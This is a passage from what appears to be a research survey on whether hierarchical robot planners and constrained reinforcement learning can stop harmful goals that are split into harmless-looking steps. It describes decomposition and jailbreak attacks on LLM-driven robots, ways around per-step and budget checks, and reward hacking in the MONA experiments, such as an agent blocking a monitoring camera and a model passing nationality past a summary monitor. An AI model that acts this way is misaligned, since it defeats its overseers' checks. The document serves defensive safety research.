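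Yin and colleagues also tried a per-step check, in which GPT-4 inspected each planned step and stopped the plan if the step seemed unsafe. The check blocked some of the explicit hazards, but it also stopped many safe tasks and made almost no difference on the long tasks, probably because those often contain no step that is dangerous on its own. For example, turning on a burner and going to water a plant are both normal steps, but it is dangerous to go and water the plant while the burner is still on. A guardrail cost could catch this if the state recorded how long the burner had been on.

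Combining features of several planners raised safe completion of the long tasks from 50% to 84%, but refusals of the generally worded hazardous requests rose only from 20% to 21%. Better planning helped the robot avoid accidents without making it much more likely to refuse a harmful request.

Later benchmarks show similar problems. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes two of them. AGENTSAFE has 1,350 hazardous tasks, and even models that perceived the hazards well refused almost none of the tasks. IS-Bench has 161 household scenarios with 388 risks, and checks whether the robot deals with each risk at the right point in the task. Prompting the model to reason about safety made its plans safer, but the model completed fewer tasks.

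*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) compared how well nine language models judge single actions with how well they plan whole tasks. The models first classified 1,000 actions as safe or unsafe in a described setting. They then planned 243 household tasks in scenes that averaged 96 objects and 12 potential hazards, such as a metal spoon left in a microwave. The models received a full written description of each scene, so poor perception couldn't explain their mistakes. The table shows results for five of the models. "Full advice" means the model received safety guidelines and examples of safe plans, then reviewed its own plan before the simulator ran it.

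| Model | Unsafe actions recognised | Safe plans, no advice | Safe plans, full advice | Safe and successful plans, full advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 37.5% | 84.8% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.4% | 30.0% | 70.0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4% | 31.3% | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 28.0% | 50.8% | 30.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 24.7% | 60.5% | 44.9% |

Farag and colleagues conclude that models can recognise unsafe actions in isolation but struggle to keep a long plan safe. Part of this gap comes from the number of hazards. A model that recognised 97.4% of hazards would avoid all of 12 independent ones 73% of the time, which is close to GPT-5 mini's 70% with full advice. The calculation is rough. For GPT-4.1 it gives 5%, far below the actual 60%, perhaps because a plan doesn't have to run into every hazard in the room. But it shows how a per-step check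 with a low error rate can become unreliable over a long plan. The number of hazards doesn't explain the much lower scores without advice, when the better models apparently failed to use knowledge they had.

In 62% of Gemini 3 Pro's unsafe tasks, the problem was a hazard left at the end, such as an appliance that was still on. A planner's guardrail could miss this kind of hazard if it tested for a fire but not for a stove still on after the last predicted step.

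All the goals in CAPSafe are innocent, so it doesn't measure how often a model would refuse a harmful one. SafeAgentBench does measure this, but its main results come from GPT-4. Most of the newer agents in DecompBench refused about nine in ten harmful office tasks when given the whole task at once, so a current household robot might refuse far more than 10% of explicit hazards.

*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, warns that attackers could manipulate a task description so that a language-model planner divides the task unsafely. A planner that finds subgoals by minimising a cost is less exposed to changes in wording. An attacker would have to change the goal, the observations, the world model or the costs, or find a harm that the guardrail doesn't cover.

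### A goal divided by the user

Suppose parents forbid their teenage son to build a treehouse until someone inspects the tree. He asks the family's robot to cut some boards and a neighbour's robot to make a ladder, then builds the treehouse himself. The first robot's planner correctly predicts a stack of boards, and the second's correctly predicts a ladder. Neither predicts a treehouse, so a guardrail against treehouses would have nothing to reject, however many levels the planners had.

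The language-model evidence applies almost unchanged to this situation, though this conclusion rests on an argument, not on experiments with planners. Glukhov and colleagues described mosaic prompts, and Jones and colleagues tested combinations of models. Both methods work because no single check covers the combined result. A check that predicts the consequences of one part still doesn't take the other parts into account.

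A planner could try to predict what the user will do next, but many people who want boards of that length are building shelves. If one such order in 50 leads to a treehouse, the planner must either refuse 49 harmless orders or allow one treehouse. A planner that minimises average cost would count only a fiftieth of the harm against each order, so it would probably cut the boards. Language-model providers face the same difficulty with subquestions that are nearly always innocent.

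Physical tasks leave more traces than a language model's answers do. If one company's robot closes a building's east exit and another company's robot is about to close the west exit, the second robot can refuse if its sensors or records cover both exits. A user can get around this by having the parts of an object made in different places, but must then transport and assemble them. This protection disappears if the planner produces designs, software or other information, which people can combine as easily as a language model's answers.

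Longer memory also helps only with the parts of a split goal that a system can access. SafeMem's graph covers what one robot has observed during one task. A provider would have to keep the record and work out which requests belong together to connect several sessions, as it would with a sequential monitor for language models. Connecting robots from several companies would also require the companies to share their records.

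### Harm that nobody intended

A series of acceptable steps can also cause harm that no one planned. Ramnauth and colleagues describe how conversational systems can drift into an unsuitable role or gradually worsen a tense situation through replies that are "locally acceptable yet globally destabilizing". A planner adds a risk because it compares many sequences and chooses the one with the lowest cost. If the cost omits a harm, the search may favour a harmful plan because it is the easiest way to reach the goal.

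Reinforcement learning experiments offer the closest evidence. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy in which at least two steps were "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for the total reward. This resembles the fire exit example, where the harm also requires two separate actions.

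One of the experiments is close to planning. On a small grid, an agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 points for each step it takes. A camera watches the hole and ends the game when it detects a box going in, so the agent should score only once. But there are two boxes, and if the agent first blocks the camera's view with one, it can score with both. Even if this took 20 extra steps, the agent would lose only 0.2 points and gain 1.

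The researchers used value iteration, which computes the best action in each state from a known model of the game. An agent that optimised only one step ahead, with guidance about which moves were useful, put one box in the hole as intended. An agent that optimised over more steps blocked the camera that its reward depended on. The fault was in the reward, not in the agent's model of the game, which was correct, so better predictions wouldn't have prevented the hack.

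In two further experiments, the researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two-step tasks. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. It earned rewards for correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole problem, and for code that passed them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were correct but too easy, so it earned high rewards for poor programs.

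In the other task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the summary. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised summaries that referred to nationality. After ordinary training, the model received almost no penalties, but changing an applicant's nationality still affected its decisions, because the summaries conveyed nationality indirectly. The two steps together therefore used nationality to decide loans, which the penalty was meant to prevent, even though the monitor checked every summary.

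MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and it changes what the agent learns to maximise. In simplified form,

ordinary training: reward for this step + expected rewards for later steps

MONA: reward for this step + approval for this step

The approval in MONA is an overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be later, made without observing what follows. An agent trained this way gains nothing from preparing a trick that would earn reward later, unless the overseer approves of the preparation itself. MONA prevented the multi-step hack in all three experiments. In the programming task, it earned lower rewards than ordinary training but produced better programs.

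The protection depends on keeping actual outcomes out of the approval. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a second, fixed model made from the summaries. The agent learned to pass nationality to that model, and the hack returned.

This result bears on LeCun's design, although Farquhar and colleagues studied training rather than planning. LeCun's critic learns from actual outcomes, so it would still reward actions for their distant effects even if the planner looked only a short way ahead. A short planning horizon therefore wouldn't give the protection that MONA gets from short-sighted optimisation. A closer equivalent would be a planner with a short horizon that relied on human judgement about which subgoals were worth reaching.

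A longer horizon has mixed effects on safety. It lets the planner detect distant harms that its guardrail recognises, such as a car reaching a wall it can no longer avoid, but it also gives the search more ways to reach a low cost through harms the guardrail misses.

MONA has drawbacks too. An agent trained with it won't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate, such as the surprising move that helped the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, so designers must keep each step small enough that a hack within it can't do unacceptable damage. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they considered too weak to justify the loss of performance.

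Sceptics of LeCun's 2022 design expect its planner to exploit errors in both parts of the cost. Suppose the intrinsic cost includes a network trained on ordinary scenes to recognise whether people are happy. The planner might find that a film of smiling faces gets a lower cost than real people do. The other part, a trained critic, has to estimate the future costs of plans unlike any in its training data, and the planner will tend to choose plans whose costs the critic underestimates.

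Even a guardrail that rejected 99.9% of harmful plans would let through ten out of 10,000, and the planner would choose one of the ten if it had the lowest task cost.

One possible reply is that the intrinsic cost scores the world model's latents rather than raw images, and the latents might distinguish a film of people from people in the room. But if the world model keeps learning, its latents may change, and a fixed cost trained on the old ones could score the new ones incorrectly. Freezing the encoder would avoid this but would also stop it from learning about new hazards. LeCun also concedes much of the criticism when he admits that guardrail design is not a solved problem.

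The objection is strongest for guardrails that have to recognise something as complicated as human happiness. A guardrail that measures a corridor's width directly is less likely to be wrong, but the planner might still choose a plan that blocks the sensor, as the agent in the grid experiment blocked the camera.

### An experiment on planners

None of the studies described so far gives a harmful goal to a world-model planner with guardrail costs at several levels and compares the result with the same goal in parts. An experimenter could do this with a two-level planner like the one in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, adding a guardrail to each level. The robot could work in a simulated building with two fire exits, where either exit may close but not both at once. Four conditions would cover the situations above:

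| Task | Who divides it | What the planner can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a state in which both exits are closed | The planner | Both exits |
| Close one exit, then the other in a new session | The experimenter | Both exits |
| Close one exit each, using two separate planners | The experimenter | Only its own exit |
| Move furniture quickly, where the fastest plan closes both exits | The planner, with no harmful goal | Both exits |

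The simulator, not the planner's own model, would record whether both exits were closed. The experimenter would count the runs in which both exits were closed even though every guardrail check had passed. The experimenter would also run harmless tasks, such as closing one exit or closing the same one twice, to measure how often the guardrails stopped acceptable plans.

To find the cause of a failure, the experimenter could replace one part of the system and repeat the run. If the harm disappeared when the guardrail received the true state of both exits, the learned representation would be the likely cause. If it disappeared only when the predictions were correct, the world model would be at fault. Testing a planner with a single level would show whether the hierarchy made a difference, and comparing hard constraints with penalties would show whether the planner had traded safety for a lower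 task cost.

If the planner rejected the whole goal but closed both exits when the experimenter split the same goal across two sessions, with the same guardrails and sensors, then splitting the goal would have allowed the harm. About 140 runs per condition would usually be enough to tell a harm rate of 5% from one of 15%.

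## Can a running total of safety costs catch a divided goal?

A running total can catch a divided goal if every part of the goal has a cost, one total covers all the parts, and the limit applies to every run. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning have studied such totals for decades, but the limit they use most often applies only to the average over many runs, which is a much weaker safeguard.

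### A limit on the average

The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward for each step. The constrained version adds a safety cost c for each step and a budget d. The agent looks for a policy that solves

maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

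where E is the average over all the runs the policy could produce.

This formulation is popular partly because the total cost has the same mathematical form as the total reward, as Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) explain in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. An algorithm can combine the two into one score, the reward minus λ times the cost. During training, it raises λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, while the average cost is above its limit and lowers λ while the average cost is below it.

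Within a single run, splitting an action into smaller ones doesn't help a planner stay under budget if the smaller costs add up to the original cost. Ten steps that cost 1 each use as much of the budget as one step that costs 10. But if the budget limits the average cost across runs, low-cost runs can offset high-cost ones. A robot that runs 99 errands at no cost and one that costs 1,000 has an average of 10, so it meets a budget of 10. A harmful task could therefore pass if the robot also does enough harmless ones.

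*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) shows how much damage can vary between runs when only the average is limited. In its example, an agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward and causes one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the run. If average damage may be at most 5, the paper's formula gives a policy that goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Average damage is then exactly 5, but about a third of runs cause more than 5 units, and about 1 in 38 cause 20 or more. If damage may be at most 5 in every run, the best policy goes left five times and then right. In this example, it earns the same average reward despite the stricter limit.

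### Stricter limits

A designer can instead limit the probability of going over budget, the average cost of the worst runs, or the cost of every run. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the first kind of limit. The table applies each kind to four policies, with a budget of 10.

| Costs of 100 runs | Average at most 10 | At most 5% of runs above 10 | Worst 5% average at most 10 | Every run at most 10 |
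|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cost 10 | Passes (10) | Passes (0%) | Passes (10) | Passes |
| 99 cost 9, one costs 14 | Passes (9.05) | Passes (1%) | Passes (10) | Fails |
| 97 cost 5, three cost 100 | Passes (7.85) | Passes (3%) | Fails (62) | Fails |
| 80 cost 5, 20 cost 25 | Passes (9) | Fails (20%) | Fails (25) | Fails |

A limit on probability ignores how bad the worst runs are. The three runs that cost 100 could cost a million each and the policy would still pass. The limit on the worst 5% takes their size into account. Statisticians call this average the conditional value at risk, and for a total cost X they calculate it as

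CVaR = the smallest value, over all choices of ν, of ν + E[max(X − ν, 0)] / 0.05

For the second policy, the best choice of ν is 9. One run in 100 exceeds it by 5, so the result is 9 + 0.05 / 0.05 = 10.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, with a suitable cost, a limit on the average implies a limit on probability, but the two are not equivalent. Suppose each step in an unsafe state costs 1. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is no higher than the average total cost, so keeping the average below 0.05 keeps the probability below 5%. But this rule would also reject a policy that spends ten steps in unsafe states in only 1% of its runs, because its average cost is 0.1.

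For a divided goal, a limit on every run fits best, because a user needs only one successful run to cause harm. But Wachi and colleagues note that such limits usually reduce the reward an agent can earn. If chance events such as a gust of wind can push the cost over the budget whatever the agent does, no policy satisfies the limit.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

To stay within a budget on every run, an agent must know how much of it it has already used. In Castellano and colleagues' example, an agent without memory can't count its moves to the left, so its only safe policy is always to go right, which earns no reward.

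Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, solve this with state augmentation. They add the remaining budget z to the state and reduce it by the cost of each step:

z[0] = d

z[t+1] = z[t] − c[t]

The agent's task cost stays the same while z is zero or more and becomes infinite once z is negative. With a budget of 10 and steps that cost 3 each, the fourth step is too expensive:

| Step | Budget before | Cost | Budget after | Result |
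|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 7 | Allowed |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 4 | Allowed |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | Allowed |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | −2 | Blocked |

A per-step limit of 3 would allow all four steps and any number after them. Wachi and colleagues prove that a total stays within its budget exactly when the cost of every step is no more than the budget left at that point. The proof requires that costs are never negative. With negative costs, an agent could go over budget and bring the total back down later.

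The same addition would fill a gap in LeCun's 2022 planner, whose total cost restarts from the next predicted state each time it replans. If the planner kept the remaining budget z in its state, every new plan would start with only what earlier actions had left. It could also subtract observed costs from z instead of predicted ones, so that prediction errors didn't build up.

A check on the next step alone can still leave the agent stranded. Suppose a robot pays 3 each time it crosses a room, in either direction, and starts at its charger with a budget of 10. It can afford three crossings away from the charger, but then it has 1 left and can't return. Castellano and colleagues therefore calculate the smallest budget k that guarantees a safe finish after taking action a in state s:

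k(s, a) = max over possible s′ of [damage on the way to s′ + min over a′ of k(s′, a′)]

The formula assumes the worst outcome of this action and the best choices afterwards. After two crossings, the robot would have 4 left but need 6 to return. A check that used k would turn it back after one room, when it would have 7 left and need 3.

To learn k, an agent only has to find out which kinds of damage can follow an action, not how likely each kind is. This usually takes fewer trials than learning the best policy. However, rare damage takes many trials to discover, and if the agent never sees it, the budget will be too small.

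### How well does Sauté RL work?

Sootla and colleagues added the remaining budget to several existing learning algorithms and tested them on simulated control tasks. They usually trained each version five times and ran 100 tests after each training. In a task where the agent swings up a pendulum while avoiding certain angles, all three main algorithms stayed within budget in every test run. Versions that limited average cost exceeded the budget in some runs.

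On a double pendulum, those versions met the limit on average because low safety costs from some starting positions offset high costs from others, even though the simulation had no randomness after the start. A limit on the worst runs helped on some tasks but still allowed many violations.

One of the other algorithms, PETS, plans its actions with a learned world model, much as LeCun proposes. When its state included the remaining safety budget, it stayed within the limit in all its tests and did slightly worse at the task. Each trained version had only 25 test runs, so this is modest evidence that the method suits planners. Even 500 runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of about 0.6%.

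The guarantee also applies only to an idealised version of the method, in which the cost becomes infinite once the budget is gone. A learning algorithm can't use infinite numbers, so Sootla and colleagues used a large finite penalty. Raising this penalty from 0 to 100 reduced violations on the double pendulum, but raising it to 10,000 or more caused new ones, probably through numerical errors. On a harder navigation task, a few runs exceeded the budget. The method also doesn't prevent violations during training. A planner could avoid needing a penalty by discarding every plan that would make z negative.

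### Dividing one budget among subgoals

In a hierarchical planner, the lower level may have its own budget for each subgoal. If each of K subgoals may cost up to e, the whole plan may cost up to

K × e

If each subgoal has a safety cost limit of 3, three subgoals can total at most 9, which is within a budget of 10 for the whole task, but four can total 12. Separate limits also favour splitting. A subgoal with a safety cost of 6 exceeds the limit, but the planner can replace it with two subgoals that each have a safety cost of 3.

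The upper level must therefore divide a single budget, so that

e₁ + e₂ + … + e_K ≤ d

The simplest way to divide a safety budget is to give every subgoal an equal share. With a budget of 10, four subgoals that need 1, 1, 5 and 1 would use only 8 in total, but equal shares of 2.5 would block the third. The upper level could instead let each subgoal draw on everything that remains. All four could then succeed with 2 left over, but the lower level might use 9 on the first subgoal to save a few seconds and leave too little for the rest.

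One compromise is to give each subgoal the share of the budget it is predicted to need and return anything unspent to the common budget. The upper level must then predict costs well, which is hard from a coarse state, and the lower level must work with whatever share it receives. Sootla and colleagues trained policies with starting budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100. These policies adapted well to test budgets of 40 and 80, but the researchers didn't test them inside a hierarchy.

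The upper level can divide a limit on the probability of failure in the same way. The chance that at least one subgoal fails is no more than the sum of the subgoals' separate chances of failing, a rule known as Boole's inequality. If the whole plan may fail at most 5% of the time, five subgoals can each have a 1% chance of failure. The rule holds even when the failures are related, though the 1% limits are then stricter than necessary.

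### A hierarchical system with a cost budget

*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) presents ITES, a system that uses safety costs at two levels. The upper level chooses a subgoal every 10 or 20 steps, and the lower level chooses the movements to reach it. Both levels are trained policies, so ITES doesn't search for a plan before each action. It does use a learned world model during training.

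A neural network called the cost model estimates the probability that a subgoal is safe, given what the agent can observe nearby. Training rewards the upper level for choosing subgoals with a high probability. This wasn't enough by itself, because the upper level sometimes chose a safe place behind an obstacle and left the lower level to find a long way round. Gorbov and colleagues therefore added a high-level cost critic, which predicts the total cost from the current state to the end of the episode. A multiplier λ sets how much weight this prediction gets:

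new λ = max(0, old λ + predicted cost − d)

Suppose λ is 2 and the budget is 25. A predicted cost of 31 raises λ to 8, and a predicted cost of 20 lowers it to 0.

The lower level is trained to avoid danger on the way to each subgoal. The world model predicts a random number of steps ahead, and the cost model scores the predicted state. Summing the costs of all predicted steps worked worse, partly because prediction errors accumulated. The lower level therefore has no running total, and only the cost critic applies a budget to the whole episode.

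The critic also doesn't receive the cost already accumulated, and it compares future cost with the full budget throughout the episode. If the robot has used 20 of its budget of 25, a subgoal with a predicted further cost of 20 still doesn't raise λ, although the total would be 40. Sauté RL would compare the predicted 20 with the remaining 5.

Gorbov and colleagues tested ITES on six simulated tasks. In two mazes, a four-legged robot incurs a safety cost of 1 for every step it spends too close to a wall. In the pushing task, a robot arm incurs the same cost for every step the object spends in a danger zone. The other three come from Safety Gym, a set of navigation tasks in which a simple robot or car incurs this cost for every step in a marked hazard. The table compares ITES with whichever one-level method did best at each task, whether or not it met the cost limit. Costs are averages over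 episodes and five training runs.

| Task | Cost limit | ITES: result | ITES: cost | Best one-level method: result | Best one-level method: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 25 | 88% success | 15.2 | 38% success | 83.6 |
| W-shaped maze | 200 | 35% success | 183 | 5% success | 154 |
| Pushing an object | 25 | 42% success | 12.8 | 5% success | 54.7 |
| Safety Gym, point robot | 40 | 19.6 reward | 32.8 | 15.8 reward | 56.2 |
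| Safety Gym, car | 40 | 18.3 reward | 21.7 | 15.2 reward | 31.7 |
| Safety Gym, point robot, reward only at the goal | 40 | 8.6 reward | 33.5 | 7.6 reward | 22.9 |

ITES had the best result on every task and met every limit on average. Several one-level methods had lower costs in the mazes, but mostly because the robot stood still. SafeDreamer, a leading method that also uses a world model, never completed the mazes or the pushing task.

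A closer comparison is with a hierarchical system that had a Lagrange multiplier but no cost model or world model. In the C-shaped maze, ITES succeeded about as often as that system, with 42% lower safety costs. Removing the safety term from either level made ITES less safe. Without the lower-level term, costs varied more because the robot sometimes entered a danger zone on its way to a safe subgoal.

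Gorbov and colleagues write that ITES consistently met the budget across training runs, but their reported costs make this doubtful. They report a cost of 15.2 ± 17.3 in the C-shaped maze. If 17.3 is a standard deviation, as in the paper's graphs, at least one result must have exceeded the budget of 25, because five results between 0 and 25 with that average can't have a standard deviation above about 14.

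The experiments test only accidental hazards. No task has a harmful goal, and no adversary tries to divide one. Each danger zone has a cost, so the tests don't include harm that appears only when several zero-cost steps combine. The results show that a hierarchy with safety terms at both levels can work better than a single level, but they don't show that it would stop a divided goal.

### Which changes does the total include?

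A designer can't list every possible harm, so some researchers use a general cost for side effects, based on how much an agent changes its surroundings. The agent then maximises

reward − β × (difference between the current state and a baseline state)

where β sets the weight of the penalty. The choice of baseline decides whether many small changes add up. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare three:

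- The starting state is how things were when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is how things would be now if the agent had never done anything.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is how things would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action.

The corridor from the fire-exit example shows the difference. Each box narrows it by 20 cm, and narrowing it by more than 110 cm blocks the exit. The table gives the change one robot would measure at the end.

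| What happened | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction, latest action | Stepwise inaction, running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot placed six boxes | 120 cm | 120 cm | 20 cm | 120 cm |
| Two robots placed three boxes each | 120 cm | 60 cm | 20 cm | 60 cm |
| The robot placed three boxes, restarted with no record, and placed three more | 60 cm | 60 cm | 20 cm | 60 cm |
| A person placed six boxes and the robot none | 120 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |

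With the stepwise baseline, each measurement covers only the latest box, so only a running total can detect the blocked exit. With the other two baselines, each measurement already includes all the robot's earlier boxes, so adding up those measurements after every box would count the first box six times and give a total of 420 cm.

Only a comparison with the starting state reveals the harm when two robots share the work. But this comparison also penalises the robot for changes that other people make, which can lead the robot to interfere with them. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a simple grid world where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. With two of the three measures of change they tried, an agent penalised for departing from the starting state took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer eating it.

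The inaction baseline avoids this problem but can lead the agent to undo what it was rewarded for. In a second grid world, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the rescue counts as a change. In several versions of the experiment, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The stepwise baseline prevented this because it penalises each change only once, when the agent makes it.

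A simple stepwise baseline can miss delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact when the baseline resets at the next step. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare what would happen with and without the agent's latest action if the agent did nothing afterward. This comparison detects that the vase will fall. It doesn't detect a first step that becomes harmful only if the agent later takes a second one, which is how a divided goal often works.

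The measure of difference also matters. One simple measure is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. If the baseline is the starting state, breaking one vase makes this impossible, so breaking 99 more adds nothing to the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability instead, which is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state.

Relative reachability penalizes further damage, but not always in proportion. Suppose a state records only which vases are intact. Breaking one vase puts half of all possible states out of reach, breaking a second removes a further quarter, and breaking a third removes an eighth. The total approaches 1 but never reaches it, so a budget of 1 would allow the agent to break every vase. Giving some states more weight could correct this, and the paper suggests it as future work.

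These experiments used tiny grid worlds and a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing. The exact calculation compares every pair of states, which is impossible for a robot with a camera. Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. A driver who does nothing on a winding road will crash, which would spill any coffee in the car, so the stepwise baseline wouldn't penalise the driver for spilling it.

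### Free steps, long tasks and restarts

Steps with zero safety cost add nothing to the running total, no matter how carefully a designer divides the budget. Cutting boards for a forbidden treehouse has zero cost if the cost function treats boards as harmless, and most of the subquestions in a decomposition attack have zero cost too. Fixed per-step costs also can't block the harmful pair of exit closures without blocking harmless pairs.

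A learned world model may predict zero safety cost for a dangerous step if its latent state leaves out the hazard, which Wang and colleagues warn can happen. Small random errors tend to cancel out in a long total, but a hazard that is always scored as zero never counts against the budget.

A limit on the running total can also block long, harmless tasks. Suppose an ordinary step has a safety cost of 0.01, because nearly every action carries some slight risk, and a step in a harmful plan has a safety cost of 0.05. A harmful plan of 100 steps then totals 5, while an ordinary task of 1,000 steps totals 10, so any budget that stops the harmful plan also stops the ordinary task. Limiting the average per step would separate these two, but a user could hide the harmful plan among 900 ordinary steps, which would lower the overall average to 0.014.

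Many constrained decision processes discount later costs, which lets an agent keep working for longer. In Sauté RL, a discount factor γ below 1 changes the update to

z[t+1] = (z[t] − c[t]) / γ

so the remaining budget grows a little after every step, like savings that earn interest. With a budget of 10, a discount factor of 0.99 and steps that cost 0.1, the next value is 9.9 / 0.99, which is 10 again. The agent can continue forever, whereas without the discount it would run out after 100 steps. Discounting therefore lets through exactly the kind of harm that someone has divided into many small steps. Sootla and colleagues used no discount for the safety budget in their own method's tests.

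Finally, a running total limits costs only until it resets. A constrained decision process normally counts costs within one episode, which lasts at most 500 steps in Gorbov and colleagues' mazes. A robot working in a building has no such natural end point. If its budget resets to 10 every morning, a user can spread a plan over several days, as with the boxes in the fire exit. A user with several accounts would likewise have several budgets, and limits on information leakage have the same problem.

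A designer could attach the budget to the thing at risk instead of the session, so that every robot in the building draws on the same total. But a budget that never resets will eventually run out through ordinary work, and someone must decide whether it is safe to refill it.

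## Can a check on the whole sequence of actions catch a divided goal?

A trajectory-level cost scores the whole sequence of states and actions, so unlike a running total, it can depend on which steps occurred and in what order. For instance, it can stop a robot from closing both fire exits on the same day while still allowing the robot to close either exit twice. This requires a record of earlier steps and a way to identify harmful combinations.

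That knowledge can come from rules people write, from examples of safe and unsafe sequences, or from a language model's judgement. All three have worked in tests, but none of the tests involved a hierarchical planner with a learned world model.

### How little a check can remember

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider asked which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program run and stopping it before a forbidden step. He described such a monitor as a security automaton, which has a set of states and a table of permitted moves between them. Each program action moves the automaton to its next state, but if the table has no move for an action, the automaton stops the program. One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a certain file. This rule needs only two states, one for before the program reads the file and one for after.

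The fire exits need three:

| State of the automaton | Robot tries to close the east exit | Robot tries to close the west exit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither exit closed today | Allowed, move to "east closed" | Allowed, move to "west closed" |
| East closed | Allowed, no change | Stop |
| West closed | Stop | Allowed, no change |

At midnight the automaton returns to the first row. It needs at least three states, because two histories must have separate states whenever some later action is acceptable after one and forbidden after the other. For example, closing the west exit is acceptable at the start of the day but not after closing the east exit. An automaton with two states would have to treat two of the three histories alike, so it would either miss a harmful plan or block a harmless one. The number of states doesn't grow with the length of the plan. Sauté RL adds a similar memory to the state,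 but it records an amount, the remaining budget, instead of an event.

Schneider showed that a monitor of this type can enforce only rules that a program breaks at a definite point and cannot then repair. "Never close both exits on the same day" is such a rule. The monitor can't enforce "Reopen every exit eventually" unless the rule has a deadline, because otherwise the robot could always reopen the exit later.

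A monitor also cannot enforce some secrecy rules, because what an observer can infer depends on what the program would have done in other circumstances, and the monitor records only one run. In the surprise party example, a monitor could enforce a stricter rule instead, such as never telling Maya both which restaurants open on Mondays and which can seat 40.

A security automaton's only response is to stop the program, which wouldn't help a robot that is stranded far from its charger.

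### Rules in temporal logic

Designers seldom write large automata by hand. They can state rules in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic, and software turns the rules into an automaton. One rule for the fire exits is

always (if the robot closes the east exit, it does not close the west exit until the next day)

A second rule with the exits swapped covers the opposite order. Someone still has to know that the building has two exits and that closing both is dangerous, which is difficult when the robot works in unfamiliar places.

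In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) use a language model to fill in such details. Their system, RoboGuard, protects robots whose planner is a language model. The designer writes a few general rules in plain English and describes the actions the robot can perform. As the robot explores, it builds a map that records named places and objects and which places it can travel between. A second language model applies each general rule to the map, reasoning step by step, and writes the results as temporal-logic formulas. This model never receives the user's instructions, so a user can't directly prompt it to relax the rules.

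RoboGuard then joins the formulas into one, turns that formula into an automaton and runs the proposed plan through it. If the plan satisfies the formulas, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces the plan with one that satisfies them.

Ravichandran and colleagues gave RoboGuard three rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. They tested seven harmful goals, including blocking an emergency exit, with ten wordings of each in three types of simulated environment. The planner used GPT-4o.

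| Type of request | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Standard jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Automatically generated jailbreak | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Automatically generated jailbreak, with access to RoboGuard's internal state | Not tested | 5.2% |

RoboGuard didn't block any of the ten safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, it stopped all 35 harmful requests. Without RoboGuard, all 35 had succeeded when the researchers used a jailbreak.

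The final plan provably satisfies the formulas, so the remaining failures came from formulas that were missing or wrong. Some involved subtle meanings, such as recognising that a hammer can be a weapon, and others complicated requirements, including rules about timing. Without step-by-step reasoning, the rate of unsafe plans in one set of environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

Catching a divided goal often requires timing rules, and the tests gave the robot each harmful goal whole, so the 2.3% figure is not an estimate of how often a divided goal would get through. RoboGuard also resets its automaton for every new plan. If the robot closed the east exit in the morning, RoboGuard would reject an afternoon plan to close the west exit only if the map recorded the first closure and the language model wrote a suitable formula. A designer could avoid relying on the map by saving the automaton's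 state between plans.

RoboGuard's most useful feature for this problem is that it can write new formulas as the map changes. In one test, the researchers told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. When a person appeared on the map, it added a formula that forbade the collision. The designer didn't have to know in advance where people would be, only that the robot must not harm them.

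### Learning a cost from labelled sequences

People can often recognise a harmful sequence afterwards even if they couldn't have written a rule against it. The safety model in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, by Siow Meng Low and Akshat Kumar, learns from such judgements, even though they label the whole sequence and don't identify the step at fault.

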